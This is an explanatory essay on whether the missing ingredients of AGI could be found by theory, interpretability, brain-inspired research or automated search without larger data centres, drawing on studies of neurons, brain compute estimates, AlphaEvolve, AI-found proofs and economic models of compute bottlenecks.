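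Researchers have since identified some of its parts. One is the induction head, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021 and 2022. It works in two attention steps. The first labels each token with the one before it, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed. If a passage has mentioned Ada Lovelace, the next "Ada" makes "Lovelace" more likely. In small models, these heads form during the same short stretch of training when the model suddenly gets better at learning from the prompt.

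Attention can also carry out a simple form of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt gives n pairs of numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the model has to predict y for a new x. A person could fit the line y = wx by starting at w = 0 and taking one step of size r that reduces half the average squared error. This gives

w = (r/n) × Σ xᵢyᵢ

and the prediction is

(r/n) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

A simplified attention step can do the same calculation. It multiplies the new x by each earlier xᵢ to measure how well they match, then adds up the yᵢ, weighted by those matches. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a new x of 3, and r = 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, which is correct. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues found that small Transformers trained on such problems did something very close to this. It is less clear how well the calculation describes a large model reading ordinary text.

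Copying and gradient descent are familiar ideas, and the idea of a network that learns how to learn was already old by the time of GPT-3. In 2001, Hochreiter and two colleagues trained an LSTM to learn new functions from examples without changing its parameters. Few people expected that predicting internet text would produce the same ability. It is therefore a good example of an idea that looked unpromising, but not of one that was far from what people already knew.

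### Neurons with one main job

These examples are fragments, and each took a lot of work to explain. Several 2026 studies test whether a network's parts are readable in general. Most focus on neurons, the units in the plain layers between a Transformer's attention layers. Each neuron computes one number per token, called its activation.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse as the features researchers had been using in their place, meaning that a similarly small number of them matter at once. For years, many researchers had thought that neurons were close to unreadable, because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the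 same ones for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into a longer list of cleaner features.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Each neuron's activation has two poles, positive and negative, and Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

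Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that extend a concept step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final state could easily call those jobs unrelated. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran more formal tests on another Qwen model. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Text produced from the descriptions could also make neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only sounded plausible would be unlikely to pass that test.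 Some neurons, however, mixed unrelated concepts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron fires on two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but in both it makes the word "John" more likely. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

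A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, so reading individual neurons still misses some of what a model represents.

### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

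A network of readable neurons can still be too complicated to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days without a break to read the descriptions for one token in the largest model. Many of those neurons may do similar things, so a much shorter summary could be enough, but nobody has shown how to write one for a whole model.

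It is also uncertain how far the findings extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' models, whose architectures are secret, though at least some of the techniques probably do. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but has moved towards work that should help with safety within 18 months. It made the change largely for practical reasons, so the change doesn't mean that full understanding is impossible.

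Language models may also be unusually easy to interpret because they learn from human writing. A network can better predict what people write if it has the concepts they write about. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers puts less pressure on a network to learn those concepts, since it rewards any method that gets the right answer. If developers rely on it more, the algorithms that networks learn could become less like human ideas.

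### Understanding afterwards and foreseeing

The main weakness in any claim about how alien the missing pieces are is that nobody can inspect an idea that nobody has had. mesaoptimizer can't give a confirmed example of a concept that is still beyond everyone, and a critic's list of pieces that turned out to be understandable leaves out whatever researchers failed to explain. The 2% to 4% of poles that Cammarata couldn't account for might be noise, or they might contain the unfamiliar algorithms. Descriptions in ordinary language are also a poor way to find a concept that ordinary language lacks.

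Understanding a piece afterwards also doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen it. A reader can follow the trigonometric method in a few minutes, but Nanda's team found it by dissecting a network that already used it. In a fairer test, researchers would write down their predictions of a network's algorithms before anyone examined its internals, and then count how many were right.

Chess offers a partial example of a distant concept. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts missing from human games. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and the players then did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to prove much. But people had studied chess for centuries without finding these ideas,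 and strong players could learn at least part of them from examples once a machine had found them.

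## Could a theorist find them without large experiments?

The grandmasters needed a machine to find those chess concepts. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for brain-like AI, thinks people could find something much more important with thought and toy models. His *Foom & Doom 1* argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that a small group could discover it and train an AGI on a handful of chips. He desperately hopes nobody succeeds soon, because he expects the result to be dangerous. If he is right, premise 3 is false for at least a few people, and AGI could be built without new data centres.

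### The case for a compact algorithm

Byrnes starts by stating, without defending it, that he believes language models will never carry out a large project alone, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue, whatever developers add to them. People can do this without outside help, so some algorithm can do it, and he concludes that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. A reader who disagrees could still accept the rest of the argument, since a much more efficient algorithm might exist even if language models can also reach AGI.

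His main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts in a random state. Even if that is wrong, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify each of an adult brain's 10¹⁴ or more connections, so the brain must learn most of what it knows. The same design served people on the African savannah and later let them invent farming, computers and rockets, without being modified for each new task.

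Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it. He concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely arrive long after they become possible, but points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites statisticians, who were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Another of his examples is the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote in 2025. He argues that a proof can take a long time to find and still be elegant. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, which counts against his prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools like a search engine.

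Byrnes next argues that the algorithm needs little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough even for training, though he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. He also expects a small group to move quickly, so he guesses that the final stage would take no more than about 30 person-years.

Byrnes bases this last guess on how the system would learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did in chess. He compares this with children who grow up without a grammatical language and create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. He argues that most of the difficult work would be over by the time such a system did anything language models can't.

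Byrnes expects even a theorist to run some experiments. He thinks the path to AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish the results, and he expects the early stages to take a lot of work. His disagreement with mesaoptimizer is about how large the experiments have to be.

### How much computing does a brain do?

The best-known attempt to answer this is Joseph Carlsmith's, which he summarised in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). His main method counts the signals between brain cells. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through connections called synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the rate of spikes, and then by the arithmetic needed to imitate the effect of each one, gives an estimate in FLOP per second. Byrnes makes the same calculation with lower numbers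 in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023):

| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably near 0.1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

Carlsmith gets the same range for the arithmetic that determines whether each neuron fires. He also scaled up from an image classifier to the whole brain, which gave 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and from models of the retina, which gave as much as 10²⁰. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

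These figures estimate how much would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks can span the river, but a better design might use fewer.

Byrnes thinks a better design would use far less compute. A laptop takes vastly longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. He suspects that imitating neurons wastes compute in the same way, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he doesn't justify that number. He therefore treats 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper bound.

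The gaming card he had in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ at its peak, which equals Carlsmith's central estimate and is ten times Byrnes's. Even if a brain needs 10¹⁷, 40,000 H100s, the low end of what Epoch AI assumes for GPT-4.5, would have provided enough compute for about 400 brains.

The comparison is weaker on memory. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could hold. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which it could not, partly because of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes still kept his overall estimate. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, told him that training would take more like 1,000 graphics cards because of memory. A chip also reaches its peak speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, while a brain's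 activity is sparse.

Training a system takes more compute than running it, but perhaps not much more if the system learns like a person. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 20 years of life would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly twice GPT-3's training compute and about 1/1,500 of GPT-6 Astra's. Using Byrnes's figure for the brain, the total would be ten times smaller.

The training time he guesses would be harder to achieve. He expects the new algorithm to need a thousandth of the compute used to train the language models of 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP if the comparison is GPT-4. That would take about two months on ten H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, and more than seven years on one RTX 4090 at full speed. Training in a couple of weeks on ten chips would require an even more efficient algorithm.

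### What evolution supplied

An estimate of the compute a brain uses during childhood leaves out the evolution that produced the newborn brain. People inherit an arrangement of brain regions, ways of adjusting connections, and drives such as curiosity. If this inheritance resembles the result of training over millions of lifetimes, a theorist would have to rediscover much of it before a small training run could succeed.

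Byrnes thinks the inheritance is more modest. It may include a good architecture and well-chosen settings, but he expects a small team could find those by trial and error. The size of the genome partly supports him. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, several hundred times the genome's 750 megabytes, so evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained language model. But 750 megabytes could still hold a very complicated program.

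The cortex also doesn't show that its algorithm is unlike current ones. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that several rival architectures now perform about as well as the Transformer, which could mean that most gains come from scale, whichever architecture developers use. The commenter also quoted Beren Millidge, who knows both neuroscience and machine learning, as writing that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, the existence proof still holds, but there may be no major discovery left to make.

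Much depends on why people learn from so few examples. A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars need far more practice. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, from June 2026, argues that teenagers are fine-tuning after "a roughly two decade-long pretraining run", so their speed doesn't prove that AI lacks a major ingredient. Byrnes agreed that the driving comparison is unfair, but said his point was that AGI doesn't exist yet. The paper's argument is less convincing for language, because a teenager has encountered thousands of times fewer words than a language model. Sights, sounds and actions may make up some of that difference, but nobody knows how much.

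### Quick ceilings or a long stream of improvements

Even if a theorist found the central idea, making it work might take an industry. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes an older dispute about this. One school, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people working on a particular approach soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, not counting gains from switching to a different approach. The other expects a long stream of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and eventually multiply efficiency by orders of magnitude.

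Byrnes sides with the first school. He cites his own breakdown of progress in language models, in which the core learning algorithm improved less than tenfold after the Transformer, excluding the Chinchilla correction. He admits that one case is weak evidence and that he hadn't checked whether image recognition followed the same pattern. An OpenAI analysis that Richard Ngo cited in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition over seven years. That is more than we would expect if algorithmic gains quickly reached a ceiling, but well short of the thousands-fold gains the second school might expect.

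Christiano is better known for expecting AI to improve gradually, but Byrnes uses the ceiling idea to argue that the jump could be sudden if a new approach soon reaches its limit and that limit is far above human ability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the main reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that the first version of a new approach would probably be inefficient, so it would first do impressive work on a very large cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also noted that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet today's models took many years of research.

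Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might consist of 20 separate innovations, each hard to find and each making a system somewhat smarter. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step too, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Both arguments are plausible, and which is right depends on the details of an algorithm that nobody has. If Greenblatt is right, a theorist could still find the missing piece without large experiments, but large laboratories would probably be the first to turn it into AGI.

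### Yudkowsky on insight and hardware

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, goes much further than Byrnes in favouring insight over hardware. In the exchange with Ngo, he said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people could get AGI onto a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after a hundred or a thousand years.

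A 1995 home computer did very roughly 10⁸ operations a second, a million times fewer than Byrnes's upper bound for the brain. Byrnes himself doubts the claim about the 286 because it can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he thinks is too little to hold what a person knows about the world. *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* argues that brains are already reasonably efficient, which would leave much less room for improvement through insight. One reader there expected better software to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before progress had to wait for new hardware.

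In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on how AI would arrive, and they and colleagues later published the exchange as a book. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could let one small project race ahead, while Hanson expected gradual gains across many projects. In a later argument over who had been right, a reader proposed a thought experiment about which would help researchers in 2008 more, a shipment of H100s with everything needed to run them, or "Attention Is All You Need" and some other recent papers.

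The best historical argument for the chips is AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Its main components were already known, but its inventors used them in a deeper network and trained it for about six days on two gaming cards. Its error rate in a competition was 15.3%, more than 10 percentage points below the runner-up's. An H100's peak speed is about 1,000 times that of a top gaming card from 2008, so one H100 could have trained AlexNet within about an hour. Researchers might then have taken neural networks seriously years earlier, although AlexNet's training photographs weren't available as a collection until 2009.

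The argument for the papers is that researchers in 2008 already had enough hardware to use them. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer that year, did about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it could have run the programs efficiently, it would have finished all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about 11 hours and trained GPT-2 in under three weeks. A hundred gaming cards might have run the Transformer experiments in about 12 days, though fitting the networks into memory would have caused some trouble. Researchers who had only the chips would still have had to think of each experiment, write the code and interpret the results. The reader who proposed the thought experiment argued that this work took more time than waiting for training runs.

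Researchers with the papers would probably have built a working Transformer sooner. But training GPT-3 required 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, which would have taken the Roadrunner supercomputer ten years. The researchers could have raised money for more machines, though they would have needed many.

Even so, "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reports which of many variants worked, and its authors learned that from experiments. A theorist in 2008 would have had to think of the Transformer without that help, and for nine years nobody did, although the hardware to test it existed. Byrnes can cite this as a valuable idea that everyone missed even though it took little compute to test, while mesaoptimizer can cite it as a case where thinking wasn't enough.

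### Brain-inspired research in 2026

The record of brain-inspired research is the most obvious problem for Byrnes's case. By his own account, researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. They have dozens of conflicting theories about its layers, and their simulations are toy models without practical uses. No brain-inspired or theory-first programme has produced a general system comparable to a language model. Byrnes expects this lack of results to last until shortly before success, so it is weak evidence against him, but it also leaves him with little evidence in his favour.

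Investors put large sums into such work in 2026. Flourish, a company looking for the brain's "core algorithm", raised $500 million in June, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). It wants AI that runs on 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop, but has not yet shown a system that matches its ambitions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Flourish is setting up a neuroscience laboratory to study cortical columns, structures that scientists believe are important for processing information. The full project should take seven to ten years, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* (2026), which relays an article in Wired. In the meantime, the company is designing a memory modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories, so that AI can keep learning while in use.

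Other groups borrow from the brain more loosely. Flapping Airplanes wants models to learn from far less data. It announced $180 million of initial funding in January, according to NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes*, but has not disclosed its research directions. In September, Sakana AI (2026) announced a group to look for alternatives to the Transformer. Its chief technology officer, Llion Jones, helped invent the Transformer and now argues that the Transformer's success has stifled the kind of research freedom that produced it. Sakana AI does not expect to need to copy a real brain, but would be surprised if no major breakthroughs remained.

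More data about the brain may not reveal its algorithm, because a model can predict how a brain will respond without anyone learning the principle behind the response. Neuroscientists now have AI models that make such predictions, but they disagree about whether these models will help explain how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

A theorist with a promising idea could easily find enough hardware to test it. One commenter on Byrnes's essay put a human lifetime of computation at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about 50,000 such runs at the 2025 price. If the missing piece is an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as a person, finding it doesn't require bigger data centres. Cheap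 computing may still have been necessary, since few people could have afforded even one such run a decade earlier.

Some ideas from theory, however, would be expensive to test. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, Gwern proposes that brains learn efficiently because they are extremely large for the amount they learn and change their connections in very big steps. Training an artificial network this way might make it generalise as well as a person. Gwern reached this idea by reasoning, partly from an article on why people forget their early childhood. But testing it would require a very large network, which Gwern predicts would perform poorly until near the end of training, so a researcher with a small budget could easily give up too soon.

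## Can automated search and AI researchers find what people miss?

A machine might find the missing pieces if people can't think of them or can't tell which of their ideas are good. Premise 4 depends on this possibility. Evolution was a search of this kind, and it produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without a theorist.

### The compute behind evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing evolution had used by adding up the activity of all animal brains since the first neurons, about a billion years ago. The brains alive at any moment, most of them in tiny animals such as nematode worms, together did about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Over very roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP, or about 100 trillion times GPT-6 Astra's training compute. The estimate leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings,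 which a computer would also have to simulate.

Nobody could repeat evolution's search literally, but engineers could search far more efficiently. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, which for most species had little to do with intelligence. Mutations are also random, unlike the changes that gradient descent makes. Cotra gave the evolutionary estimate 10% of the weight in her forecast and relied mostly on smaller ones.

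The figure could also be much too low, because intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rarely that happens. If it happens on one in 10²⁰ planets with life, Earth's history would look the same to us, but a search with an even chance of success would need something like 10²⁰ times as much compute. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed this objection in 2012 and offered a partial answer. Octopuses and crows evolved good problem-solving separately from our ancestors, and our existence didn't depend on their doing so. This suggests that evolution probably reaches that level fairly readily. But it went from there to human intelligence only once, so the objection still applies to that later stage.

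Evolution therefore proves that premise 4 is possible on the growth reading, but we can infer little from it about the resources required. It produced a 750-megabyte genome that builds a brain able to learn. Lehman describes this as a slow learning process that designed a faster one, and researchers have copied the arrangement.

### Propose, train, score, vary

In meta-learning, an outer program proposes a learning algorithm, trains networks with it and scores how well they do. It then changes the algorithm based on the scores and repeats. The process could in principle supply pieces that ordinary training can't, such as a way for a network to keep adjusting its parameters after release.

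Scoring a candidate algorithm takes at least one training run, so a search that tries thousands of candidates has to keep the networks small. It will tend to drop any algorithm that, like method B in the earlier example, performs worse than the alternatives at small scale but better at large scale.

People also have to decide what the search may vary. If it may vary almost anything, nearly all the candidates are useless. Google's AutoML-Zero, from 2020, started with empty programs and used an evolutionary search to fill them with basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, plus some refinements that researchers already used. That is impressive for a search that began with nothing, but its main discovery was an idea from the 1980s. If people restrict what the search may vary, many more candidates work, but most are variants of known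 methods.

### A machine-made rule for reinforcement learning

The best result so far is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reinforcement-learning agents usually learn to predict as well as to act. The standard prediction is a value, the total future reward the agent expects from its situation, and people write the equations for learning it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether automated search could replace even the idea of a value. The search, run in toy environments, found a rule with its own alternative to values. The rule also worked on Atari video games, though at a level the paper called only "non-trivial".

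Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) reported a much stronger rule in *Nature*. In their method, each agent makes extra predictions with no predefined meaning. A separate neural network, the meta-network, uses the agent's predictions and rewards to determine how the agent should change. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its updates don't help the agents at first. Hundreds of agents can train in parallel under the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The program then calculates a meta-gradient, which gives the small change to the meta-network that would most improve the agents' later performance, and makes that change. After many rounds, the team stops changing the meta-network and uses it as the rule for training new agents.

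Disco57, the rule discovered on 57 Atari games, beat or competed with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including sets of games not used in its discovery. Searching across more environments, and more varied ones, produced stronger rules. In this case, rules discovered with smaller networks also worked for agents with many more parameters.

*GREMLIN* (2026), a follow-up, puts the experience behind Disco57's best version at about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion steps in total. That equals 72 years of play at 15 steps a second. *GREMLIN* uses the same procedure with 32 small agents and about 225 million steps, roughly 150 times fewer. Its agents receive short lists of numbers instead of images, and their lifetimes are at most a million steps, compared with up to 200 million for Disco57's agents. The team chose the shorter lifetimes mainly to save money and didn't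 establish that they were long enough for learning to settle. A small budget is therefore enough to run this kind of search, but perhaps not to find a rule as good as Disco57.

The discovered predictions were new but not very strange. Some were predictions of large rewards, and others were of how undecided the agent would be about its next actions. Nobody had told the agents to predict these things, but a person can describe each one in a sentence.

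In a *Nature* commentary, Lehman explains why the result stayed fairly close to existing methods. Lehman thinks the main conceptual advance came from people, who found a way to express possible rules that was broad enough to include new ones and smooth enough to search. Truly different conceptions of reinforcement learning lay outside that search space, and including them would take new human insights. The search also took the reward as given, although nobody knows how to design reliable rewards for complicated real-world tasks. Lehman also thinks a meta-gradient is unlikely to produce boundless innovation, because it improves a single rule in small steps.

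### AlphaEvolve

Language models that write code are the obvious alternative, because they can propose larger changes and draw on published work. Google DeepMind announced one such system, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it evolves a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites a few of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. The system keeps only the best correct programs, but it also deliberately maintains variety, for example by letting groups of programs evolve separately, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

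AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best comparable method, which dates from 1969, used 49. AlphaEvolve also reduced the training time of Google's language models by 1%, mainly by finding a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. Both problems were decades old, and a program could quickly score attempts at either one.

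In a later project, *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for learning algorithms for games such as poker, in which some information is hidden from players. The usual method is to calculate, after each round, how much better every other action would have done, and to play the better ones more often. AlphaEvolve found a version that changes how much weight it gives to past rounds depending on how volatile the results are. It beat the leading hand-designed versions, and the researchers considered some of its mechanisms unintuitive, but it is still a variant of a method that people invented in 2007.

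People write the problem description, the first program and usually the evaluator for these searches. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Finding these could be the hardest part of searching for a missing piece of AGI. A team looking for an algorithm for learning on the job would need a score that improves as candidates get closer to it, and a small network's loss on internet text might not improve in that way.

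Automated search has therefore found things that people missed, which supports premise 4. But those finds have all been close to methods people already had. This could be a limit of the approach or only of the budgets and search spaces used so far.

### Theorising by machine

Other AI systems find results by reasoning. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that no algorithm can solve a certain problem much faster than known ones do. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof and published it in October 2026. The first assumption was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known algorithms took about n² steps for n numbers, and computer scientists had used the belief that nobody could lower the exponent to argue that many other problems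 were hard too. The paper lowers it to 1.9992. The second assumption was about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, and there the paper lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. The result is important for theory. A machine found the algorithm by reasoning, after researchers had tried for decades to find one or had assumed that none existed.

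On December 2, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, in a paper signed by its model Claude. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved rule for moving the points of a space) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. That part has to be a closed subspace larger than the single point zero. The proof constructs an operator that maps no such part into itself, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

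The paper is five pages long, so what mathematicians had missed was simple enough for them to follow, unlike the 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers. The kind of answer was also familiar, because Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples in other kinds of space by the 1980s.

These results are consistent with premise 3 as mesaoptimizer worded it, because the premise is about what most researchers would find by thinking, and most mathematicians did not find these. But the results undercut mesaoptimizer's inference that if people can't think of the missing pieces, large experiments will have to reveal them. A machine that thinks better than people might think of them without experiments.

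They also support premise 1, since only a great deal of compute, along with good training methods, could produce such a theorist. But compute plays a different role here than in mesaoptimizer's argument, because once companies have built the theorist, it doesn't need a bigger data centre to come up with its next idea.

Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a proof checker can verify each step mechanically with little computation, and a correct proof stays correct. A learning algorithm may be only a page long and still need an expensive training run to show whether it is better. If the algorithm is meant to let a system improve over a year of work, the test has to include something like a year's worth of experience. AI theorists might reduce the need for such tests by proving more about how networks learn, but theorems about learning so far mostly cover networks much simpler than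 the ones developers use.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

If AI could do all of a researcher's thinking, a company could run a vast number of AI researchers, but they would share the same chips for their experiments. Some forecasters still expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to this view. That objection is close to mesaoptimizer's argument, applied to AI researchers.

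Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute. They describe research effort F as a combination of research compute K and labour L:

F = (γKᵖ + (1 − γ)Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. The difference is enormous when labour grows a lot. With the two inputs equally important at the start, a thousandfold increase in labour and no extra compute gives:

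| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 330-fold |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how firms responded to price changes, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms used much more of it per employee, which gives σ = 2.58. On this estimate, better-chosen experiments can replace a lot of compute.

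Their second version counts experiments instead of compute. It assumes that useful experiments must grow with the latest models, so the number a firm can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, multiplied by a factor x for extrapolating from smaller runs. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, but firms did not replace experiments with researchers. The resulting estimate is σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

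Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to show which version is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much compute for research as for training. If the true ratio changed over time, their second estimate could be badly distorted, though a constant error would do no harm. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, which suggests that the assumed ratio was far too low but doesn't show whether the true ratio changed.

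The factor x may matter more than either estimate. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but if AI researchers learned to extrapolate from runs a tenth of that size, they would get ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips, at least for ideas whose advantage shows up in small runs.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

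In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner if compute and staff stay fixed. In their model, it does if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. They avoid choosing a formula for substitution.

The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. They set it at 1, assuming that both have tripled each year. The second is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how many points the index rises when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They put this at 6.5, based on how the index rises with training compute. With these values, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point raised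 research effort by at least about 15% (1/6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks, but by 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is probably too high, and they expect the gain per point to be increasing.

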